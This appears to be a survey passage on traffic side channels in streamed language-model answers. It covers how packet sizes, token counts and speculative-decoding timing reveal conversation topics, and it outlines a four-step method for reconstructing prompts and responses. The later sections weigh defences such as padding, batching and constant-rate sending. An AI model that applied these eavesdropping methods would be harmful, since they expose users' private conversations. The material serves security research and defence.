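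About 98 per cent of GPT-4o's packets held exactly two tokens, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the token counts except the answer's length, and the classifier did no better than guessing. Answer length alone was therefore not enough to identify the topics of GPT-4o's answers, which makes it less likely that length explains the DeepSeek result.

The researchers did not run the same model with speculation switched off, a test that would have settled the matter. They also reconstructed some of the trace information from the readable API output while capturing the packets, so the table may slightly overstate how well an eavesdropper with only the packets would do.

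*NetEcho*'s result for GPT-4o may be compatible with Soleimani and colleagues' success on ChatGPT, although the two seem to conflict, because the ChatGPT attack also used token sizes. Adding character lengths raised *NetEcho*'s accuracy on the GPT services from near-chance to between 73 and 92 per cent. Another possible explanation, which *NetEcho* suggests, is that OpenAI either uses additional optimisations or deliberately rearranges its packets.

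The test prompts were new to the classifier, which makes this test more realistic than the paraphrasing experiment of Wei and colleagues. However, the medical prompts came from a synthetic dataset and shared a rigid format, and each answer had to come from a short list of diseases. On DeepSeek and vLLM, accuracy from the counts alone was 13 to 19 percentage points lower for the more varied legal prompts than for the medical ones.

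### Reconstructing a question and its answer

*NetEcho*'s main aim was to recover the text of the conversation. A "conversation" here means one prompt and one response. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the service thousands of prompts and stores the text and traffic of each exchange.
2. A retrieval model finds the stored exchanges whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
3. A local language model uses those exchanges as examples and writes a likely response. At each step, it may choose only tokens whose character lengths fit the victim's packets.
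4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

The researchers report a success rate of 95 per cent, counting a recovery as successful if its similarity to the original, averaged over the prompt and the response, was at least 50 per cent. That is a low threshold for the medical data, because the stored prompts that the attack retrieved already had a semantic similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the victim's. After the recovery steps, the similarity was between 0.94 and 0.96. An attacker who copied the closest stored prompt would have done about as well.

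The legal data is a better test. Retrieved prompts scored 0.47, and the attack raised this to between 0.54 and 0.58. The attack improved the responses much more. On the DeepSeek website, their character-level similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.90. But much of this gain came from the constraint on character lengths, which would be available without speculative decoding.

The attack was cheap. The initial recordings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o cost about $40, and recovering 1,200 exchanges took about 150 hours on GPUs. In a larger test on GPT services, the researchers spent about $1,000 to collect 80,000 exchanges on 100 legal topics, some much rarer than others. The classifier picked the right topic 92 per cent of the time on the website and 80 per cent of the time on the API, though this was still a closed-world test. It relied on lengths because token counts were useless on those services.

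### Kinds of prompt in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026 tests the broader question of whether traffic reveals the kind of task a user has set. Their abstract gives a mean accuracy of 76.7 per cent across six categories. The 67.4 per cent quoted earlier comes from their detailed results for prompts the classifier had not seen, and is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve. The classifier recognised 80 per cent of the summarising tasks but 53 per cent of the code-generation tasks.

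Pouryousef and colleagues ran models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server and assumed a closed world. They do not mention speculative decoding, so their benchmark is useful here for the experiments that changed the conditions between training and testing.

In one of these, the classifier identified which of ten models had produced the traffic with 93.2 per cent accuracy under the conditions it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 69.5 per cent when the prompts were wrapped in extra instructions, and to between 75 and 89 per cent when the temperature changed, depending on the new setting. Identifying a model is easier than identifying a question, so the same changes might reduce accuracy more when an attack tries to identify a single question.

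### Conditions that the fingerprinting study left open

Wei and colleagues used target models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The leak seems to persist in larger models, such as the 32-billion-parameter model on *NetEcho*'s vLLM server and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The tests on these larger models used ten topics instead of 50 individual questions, so it is still unclear how precisely the counts from a large model can identify a question.

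Wei and colleagues only simulated a busy server, whereas *NetEcho* collected its DeepSeek results from a live service with other customers. Sending DeepSeek the same query twice produced traces that differed only slightly. On GPT, unexplained bursts of packets made some of the count traces impossible to reproduce. The pattern can therefore survive on a shared server, but whether it does can vary from one company's service to another.

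An operator may shorten the drafts when the server is busy, a choice the NVIDIA tests described earlier support. *NetEcho*'s vLLM results suggest that shorter drafts offer little protection on their own, since reducing n from 6 to 3 lowered accuracy from counts by only one to four points. But the researchers trained and tested the attack at the same n, so the result does not cover an attacker who made recordings when the drafts were longer or shorter. Recording at several times of day would help the attacker but would require more queries.

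Software updates cause a similar mismatch. Carlini and Nasr saw one timing attack stop working within about a month. Packet formats also change. By the time of *NetEcho*, OpenAI's API no longer grouped tokens in strict pairs, which defeated the version of Weiss and colleagues' attack that relied on them. Further training of the model can also change the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, one with extra training in scientific reasoning, and their classifier recognised each almost every time. Traces recorded before such an update may therefore be a poor match for the updated model's traffic.

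A hidden system prompt affects the attacker's recordings in the same way as the victim's if both use the same application, so the attacker doesn't need to read it. But it does make a private copy of the model a poor substitute for the application. *NetEcho* gave the same medical prompts to a local model and to the commercial services, and the answers had a character-level similarity of only 0.27. It mentions system prompts and later training as possible reasons. Applications that add each user's medical records or past conversations to the prompt are harder to attack, because the attacker can't reproduce that data.

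Many current models also reason at length before they answer. If the service streams the reasoning, the attacker gets a much longer trace. If it hides the reasoning, the attacker sees only a delay during that stage and has to rely on the final answer. Whisper Leak worked well in both cases, scoring above 99 per cent against DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning, and 98.9 per cent against OpenAI's o1-mini, which hides it. Those scores again come mainly from packet sizes. Long reasoning could do more to hinder an attack that fingerprints one exact question, since a different line of reasoning can lead to a differently worded answer.

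Long conversations helped Carlini and Nasr tell medical conversations from programming ones. McDonald and Bar Or expect them to help Whisper Leak too, but did not test this. But long conversations also make an exact question harder to fingerprint, because each reply depends on everything that came before. An attacker who has recorded replies to "What causes Shingles?" as an opening question has no recording of the reply to the same question after ten minutes of discussion about a rash.

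The nearest evidence comes from groups of AI agents, which call a model many times during one task. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of ten kinds of task a group was doing. Using one agent's traffic, they were right 66.5 or 78 per cent of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. Using traffic from up to four agents, they were right about 85 per cent of the time. But when they trained on groups organised one way and tested on groups organised the other way, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

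### What companies disclose about speculation

An attacker can train a classifier on whatever pattern a service produces without knowing whether the service uses speculative decoding. Researchers and customers need that information to tell which leak they are observing.

Some companies have publicly described their use of speculative decoding. Wei and colleagues cite announcements by Google and by Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells access to models running on them. DeepSeek has published its multi-token prediction design. Besides the serving software named earlier, Hugging Face's also has built-in support, according to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

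An announcement or a software feature doesn't show most of what determines how much a service leaks on a given day. That depends on whether speculation is switched on for the model, where the guesses come from, how long the drafts are, and whether the server sends each iteration in one packet. For the GPT services, *NetEcho* reports only that it observed no speculative decoding in the traffic. A provider might be using speculation while sending a steady stream of two-token packets, and an outsider could not tell.

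### Improving attacks and rare targets

McDonald and Bar Or describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. They enlarged the GPT-4o dataset to 121,111 conversations, and all their classifiers kept improving with more training data. They also note that an attacker can watch the same person repeatedly.

Observing a user repeatedly can overcome even a very low base rate. Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, and the classifier from the earlier example has 98 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms. If its errors are independent, a user with one flagged conversation has about a 1 per cent chance of being someone who regularly asks about the topic. The chance rises to 49 per cent after two flagged conversations in a row and 99 per cent after three.

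Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A bank employee who often asks about compliance might set off a money-laundering detector every time for the same mistaken reason. The calculation also assumes an unbroken run. A heavy user with 200 unrelated conversations would produce about two false alarms anyway.

Research on website fingerprinting, an older attack that identifies websites from encrypted traffic, supports caution about laboratory results. Pouryousef and colleagues note that later studies with real traffic and changing networks showed that laboratory performance may not carry over. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks at traffic analysis as a way for companies to find unauthorised AI agents on their computers, lists practical limitations. The observer needs a capture point on the network path and separately trained models for each agent and provider. The result is only probabilistic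 and does not identify the user.

Some of those obstacles matter less to an internet provider or a government, which can already capture the traffic and can often link a connection to a customer. The base rate is also much higher for an attacker who watches a specialised service. If a clinic's chatbot receives 50 equally common questions, each makes up 2 per cent of the traffic. The closed-world accuracies of Wei and colleagues are then a reasonable guide if patients choose from fixed wordings. If patients type questions in their own words, the paraphrasing experiment is more relevant, and its accuracies were below 45 per cent for every method.

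On many general chatbot services, traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation, mostly through token lengths. On DeepSeek, token counts alone revealed a good deal. But none of these studies used a speculation trace to identify an exact question in the open traffic of a commercial service.

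## Defences and what they cost

A provider can stop this leak by turning off speculative decoding or streaming, but users would then wait longer for answers. Other defences keep both features and disguise the traffic, which adds bytes, delay or both. An eavesdropper can use both packet size and packet timing, and most defences hide only one of them.

### Turning off speculation or streaming

Without speculative decoding, every run of the target model yields one token, so an attacker learns nothing from the token counts. But generation is slower: at the speeds Chen and colleagues measured for Chinchilla, a 500-token summary would take about 7 seconds instead of 3.7. Another leak may also get worse. If each packet holds a single token, an attacker can infer that token's length from the packet's size, which is the information Weiss and colleagues' attack relies on.

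Turning off streaming hides the pattern of guesses even if speculative decoding stays on, because the server sends the finished answer in one piece. The user sees nothing for 3.7 seconds instead of reading along from the start. An eavesdropper still sees the size of the answer and how long it took, and can divide one by the other to get a rough average for how often the guesses succeeded, but not a whole trace. Turning off streaming makes little difference to software that needs the complete answer before it can act. In November 2025, Microsoft advised users worried about privacy to choose non-streaming models.

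### Padding every packet to the same size

Wei and colleagues padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes. They chose this size because one recent method can produce up to 128 tokens in an iteration, and 1,024 bytes allows eight bytes per token. The attack's accuracy fell to between 2 and 4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing.

For REST and BiLD, accuracy was exactly 2 per cent in all three experiments, or five test traces out of 250. A classifier that gives the same answer every time gets this score, so the classifier probably could not tell the padded traces apart, even by their length. On a real connection, an eavesdropper could still count the packets, which would give the number of iterations in the answer if each iteration sends one packet.

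Even when packets are all the same size, their timing can leak information. The leak should be small if every iteration drafts the same number of tokens, because the iterations then take about equally long. In BiLD, however, the small model drafts tokens until its confidence falls below a threshold. Longer drafts take longer to generate, so the gaps between packets would still reveal roughly how long each draft was.

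### Where the factor of 230 comes from

Wei and colleagues reported that this padding increases the data sent to 230 times the original number of bytes. They counted only the bytes of text, so the figure implies that an average packet held 1,024/230, or about 4.5 bytes, before padding.

Real packets also carry a wrapper. If it takes up 150 bytes, as on the Claude service that Carlini and Nasr measured, the comparison becomes

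(150 + 1,024) / (150 + 4.5) ≈ 7.6

An answer sent in 250 packets would grow from about 39 to 294 kilobytes. The relative increase is large, but for one user the total is still smaller than many photographs.

A provider could also choose a smaller size. REST and BiLD yield at most 11 tokens per iteration, so at 16 bytes per token, 176 bytes would be enough for nearly all packets. The server would have to split the rare packet that did not fit. With the same wrapper, traffic would only about double.

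The figure of 4.5 bytes is suspiciously low, because it is about the length of one English token and many packets hold several. Wei and colleagues may have calculated the increase for each packet separately and then averaged, which gives great weight to tiny packets. For example, padding a one-byte comma to 1,024 bytes multiplies its size by 1,024, while padding a 20-byte burst multiplies its size by 51. The average is about 538, but the two packets together grow only 98-fold. If they averaged this way, the total increase in text bytes was well below 230-fold.

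### Random padding

A method with lower overhead adds a random number of bytes to each packet, from zero to a chosen maximum. The table shows the attack's accuracy on the varied medical questions at temperature 0.8, with 20 training traces per question. The last column gives the increase in text bytes across the three methods.

| Maximum padding | Lookahead decoding | REST | BiLD | Text bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
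| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | 1× |
| 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5–1.9× |
| 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2–2.8× |
| 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48% | 5.2% | 3.1–4.6× |
| 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1–8.2× |

On the symptom questions, padding of up to 48 bytes left attack accuracy at 34.4 per cent for REST and about 5 per cent for lookahead decoding and BiLD, while multiplying the text bytes by 5.4 to 8.7. With a 150-byte wrapper, the same padding would increase total traffic by about 16 per cent. It therefore gives those last two methods most of the protection of fixed padding with a small fraction of the overhead.

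An attacker who records the same answer many times can average out the noise from random padding. Padding of 0 to 48 bytes has a mean of 24 bytes and a standard deviation of about 14. In the Zolvane example, the five-token burst contains 21 bytes of text, and the drug's name contains 8. The padding can easily hide that 13-byte difference in a single recording. Over 25 recordings, the standard deviation of each packet's average size falls to 14/√25, or 2.8 bytes, and the burst stands out again.

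Combining recordings works only if the victim receives nearly the same answer each time and the attacker knows which recordings belong together. Software that sends an identical request every morning would meet both conditions, as would the attack in which Carlini and Nasr make the victim's device repeat a question. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who combines recordings, because their classifier had to identify each of the five traces of a question separately.

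An attacker might also do better with a single trace. As a customer, the attacker can read the padding in their own recordings and subtract it, which leaves a clean template for each answer. A template can then match the victim's trace only if every packet in the trace is 0 to 48 bytes larger than the corresponding packet in the template. If a wrong template is ten bytes too large for one packet, that packet still passes the test 39 times out of 49. With 20 such packets, the template passes about 1 per cent of the time. This only works if the model repeats an answer almost word for word, but it suggests that a better attack could do more against random padding than the random forest in the table.

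### Sending several iterations together

Token aggregation holds back the tokens from several iterations and sends them in one packet. Wei and colleagues tested it with 20 iterations per packet at temperature 0.8. When the attacker knew the exact questions, the attack's accuracy fell as low as 9.2 per cent for lookahead decoding and 11.2 per cent for BiLD, but was still 52 per cent for REST. On paraphrased questions, it fell to 5.2 per cent for lookahead decoding, 4 per cent for BiLD and 17.6 per cent for REST.

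Grouping the output of every 20 iterations hides the order of counts within each group, but the eavesdropper still sees the total. An answer of 200 iterations gives ten totals, easily enough to distinguish 50 questions if the totals are repeatable. REST's fingerprints depended heavily on the number of characters, and the text from 20 iterations can still differ by dozens of bytes between answers.

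Aggregation adds no bytes, and it can save some if the server puts all the tokens in one wrapper, but it makes the display jerkier. Chunks of text would arrive about every 0.4 seconds with 21-millisecond iterations, as on Chinchilla, and every 1.6 seconds with 80-millisecond iterations.

The server could instead wait for a fixed number of tokens before sending each packet. Every packet would then contain the same number of tokens, however many iterations it took to fill. The GPT-4o service in *NetEcho* came close to this, which is why its token counts could not be used to infer the topic. The server would still need to hide character lengths and the time between packets.

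McDonald and Bar Or simulated this kind of batching by merging packets they had already recorded. Groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models they tried. GPT-4o mini was an exception they could not explain: the attack's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. Two Qwen services from Alibaba already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99 per cent on them. A provider therefore can't assume a particular batch size is safe without testing it on its own traffic.

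### Splitting packets and adding dummies

Wei and colleagues also propose packet splitting but did not test it. The server would send the tokens from each iteration in separate packets, spread over the time until the next iteration finishes. An eavesdropper could still count the packets in that period, so the server would also limit their number and carry extra tokens over to later iterations.

Suppose the server can send at most two tokens per iteration. Iterations that yield 3, 1 and 2 tokens would appear as 2, 2 and 2, but iterations that yield 1, 1 and 5 would appear as 1, 1 and 2, followed by the three leftover tokens. The two failed guesses are still visible because the server had no other tokens to send. The limit also slows output. If the average iteration yields 2.8 tokens, as in Chinchilla's summaries, 80 tokens would be waiting after 100 iterations.

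Dummy packets can fill the gaps between real packets without delaying any text. McDonald and Bar Or simulated adding them at random intervals, which typically increased traffic two to three times. The score of an attack that used only packet sizes fell from 87.8 to 70.8 per cent on Microsoft's DeepSeek-R1 service, but only from 98.2 to 93.8 per cent on GPT-4o mini.

*NetEcho* reports a simulation that inserted dummy packets, copied from real ones, at random places. Adding up to 20 per cent dummies usually made little difference. With 50 per cent, topic accuracy on the DeepSeek API fell from over 90 to about 23 per cent, but it stayed between 82 and 90 per cent on a website built on GPT. Some results are erratic. In one case, accuracy rose from 69 to 94 per cent as the share of dummies went from 1 to 5 per cent. The classifier's training was probably unstable, which may also explain some of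 the large falls in accuracy.

### Sending at a constant rate

Carlini and Nasr recommend that the server send one token at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and holds back the rest. The eavesdropper then sees the same timing whether or not the guesses succeed.

They estimated the defence's delay and extra bandwidth from the timing of GPT-4o's answers. With an interval of 10 milliseconds, the defence adds almost no delay but increases bandwidth by 50 to 300 per cent, because many of the messages are empty. With an interval of 80 milliseconds, at least 90 per cent of the messages carry real data, bandwidth rises by less than 10 per cent, and the estimated delay is 4 to 13 milliseconds per token. They did not run the attack again with the defence in place, but if the attacker sees only arrival times, a perfectly regular stream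 would reveal only the length of the answer.

The estimates for the two intervals are hard to reconcile. If 10-millisecond intervals add 50 to 300 per cent, real tokens must arrive every 15 to 40 milliseconds on average. A server that sent one token every 80 milliseconds would then fall behind by 40 to 65 milliseconds per token, far more than the estimated 13. A provider would need to measure the delay on its own service before choosing an interval.

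Packets sent at a constant rate must also be a constant size. If empty messages are smaller than full ones, the eavesdropper can discard them and recover much of the original rhythm. If full messages vary in size, their sizes reveal the lengths of the words.

Sending one token per interval also works poorly with speculative decoding, because a slow rate wastes the speed-up and a fast one means sending many empty messages. Larger packets would help. Chinchilla with speculative decoding produces about 11 tokens every 80 milliseconds when summarising and 14 when writing code, so a packet with room for 14 tokens every 80 milliseconds would keep up with both on average. About a fifth of the space would be empty during summaries.

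At 16 bytes per token plus a 150-byte wrapper, each of these packets would be 374 bytes. An unprotected server that sent one packet per iteration would send about 620 bytes in the same time, because it would need nearly four wrappers. In this example, hiding both size and rhythm would therefore save bandwidth. The user would typically wait some tens of milliseconds longer, and more during long runs of successful guesses. None of these studies tested such a design, and an observer could still roughly estimate the answer's length from the number of packets.

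### Why hiding one signal may not be enough

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, divide what encrypted traffic reveals into separate terms for packet size, direction and timing. In a streamed answer, nearly all the data travels from the server to the user, so direction adds little and the sum reduces to

I(question; traffic) = I(question; size) + I(question; timing | size)

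The second term is what an observer who already knows the packet sizes can learn from timing. If the server makes all packets the same size, the first term becomes zero, but the second becomes everything an observer can learn from timing alone. On a server that sends one packet per token, this could be the full speculation trace.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on visits to 95 websites over Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a site. Tor sends data in units of 512 bytes, so sizes revealed almost nothing, but the direction of traffic revealed 0.64 bits. A defence that adds dummy packets removed 63 per cent of the information from direction and left a small but measurable amount of information in the timing.

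Traffic from language models has the same problem. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the kind of prompt, and its accuracy fell by only about eight percentage points without packet sizes.

### What providers have deployed

Most of the known countermeasures use random padding, which providers introduced to hide token lengths rather than the guesses made in speculative decoding. In March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare added a field called "p", containing a string of random length, to each message in a streamed answer. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows how packet size had revealed token length, with "Port" travelling in a 95-byte packet and "ug" in a 93-byte one. Cloudflare also pads answers from other companies' models when customers route them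 through its gateway. Customers did not have to change their software, because it ignores the extra field.

McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and others never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft use a field called "obfuscation", while Mistral and Cloudflare use one called "p".

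According to OpenAI's documentation, the field is on by default and adds a small amount of data, and developers who trust their network can switch it off. OpenAI says the field is there to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests making them equal, whereas Microsoft describes text of random length. The difference matters because an attacker can average out random padding but not padding that always brings a packet to the same size.

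*NetEcho* reports stronger protection on the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which combine tokens and pad the result so that an eavesdropper sees only packets of several thousand bytes. This is the only one of seven common set-ups that *NetEcho* describes as fully defended, and the researchers did not attack it. Its use by three large companies suggests that the overhead of heavy padding is acceptable, at least on a company's own website.

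### What still leaked

McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's padding on GPT-4o mini and found that it lowered their attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. They suggest that the remaining signal comes from timing and cumulative packet sizes, but still think the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk.

Their earlier projections support that judgement for rare topics. For two unprotected services on which the attack scored 91 to 93 per cent, they projected that 2.3 per cent of alarms would be correct if one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic and the attacker wanted to catch a tenth of those conversations. An eavesdropper on a specialised service, where the topic is common, would still find a score of 92.9 per cent useful.

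More seriously for speculative decoding, *NetEcho* found that simulated padding left the attack with only token counts, but that these were still enough to identify more than half of the topics on vLLM and DeepSeek.

The message format helps explain why padding can leave the token counts exposed. On the DeepSeek API, each token had its own 264-byte wrapper, even when several tokens shared a packet. One packet with three tokens was 804 bytes long, but only 12 of those bytes were text. Padding of 37 characters, the longest in Cloudflare's published example, would hide the word lengths in such a packet, but an eavesdropper could still easily tell three wrappers from two. Wei and colleagues' results for random padding are based only on the bytes of text, so they may overstate how well it protects a service with this format.

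Padding can also be removed before the answer reaches the user. Many companies build chat websites on another provider's API. Their server receives the padded stream, takes out the text and sends it to the user's browser one token at a time, usually without padding. The provider's defence then protects only the connection between the two companies, and someone on the user's wireless network can observe the unpadded stream. *NetEcho* found that popular tools for building such websites do not support padding.

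### Defences inside the serving software

Serving software is a natural place for a defence because it can detect when each iteration ends and control when the tokens are sent. *Mirage* (2026) puts its defence there, although it protects against a different leak, the timing of shared prompt caches. It warns that delaying only the first token of a streamed answer is unsafe, because the model keeps generating tokens during the delay and they queue behind the first. *Mirage* therefore records when each piece of the answer left the graphics processor and shifts the timing of the whole answer.

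Delaying every piece of a response by the same amount would hide whether the prompt was in the cache, but the gaps between pieces would still reveal the pattern of successful guesses. To hide that as well, the software would have to send the pieces on a fixed schedule.

*Mirage* also limits its overhead by holding back groups of responses only when the requests look like an attack. This is possible because a cache attacker has to send probes to the service. An eavesdropper who records someone else's answer leaves no trace on the server. The provider might notice an attacker collecting training data, but a few hundred ordinary medical questions, spread over several accounts and days, would be hard to distinguish from normal use. A defence against fingerprinting therefore has to cover every streamed answer, even though no one is eavesdropping on the great majority of them.
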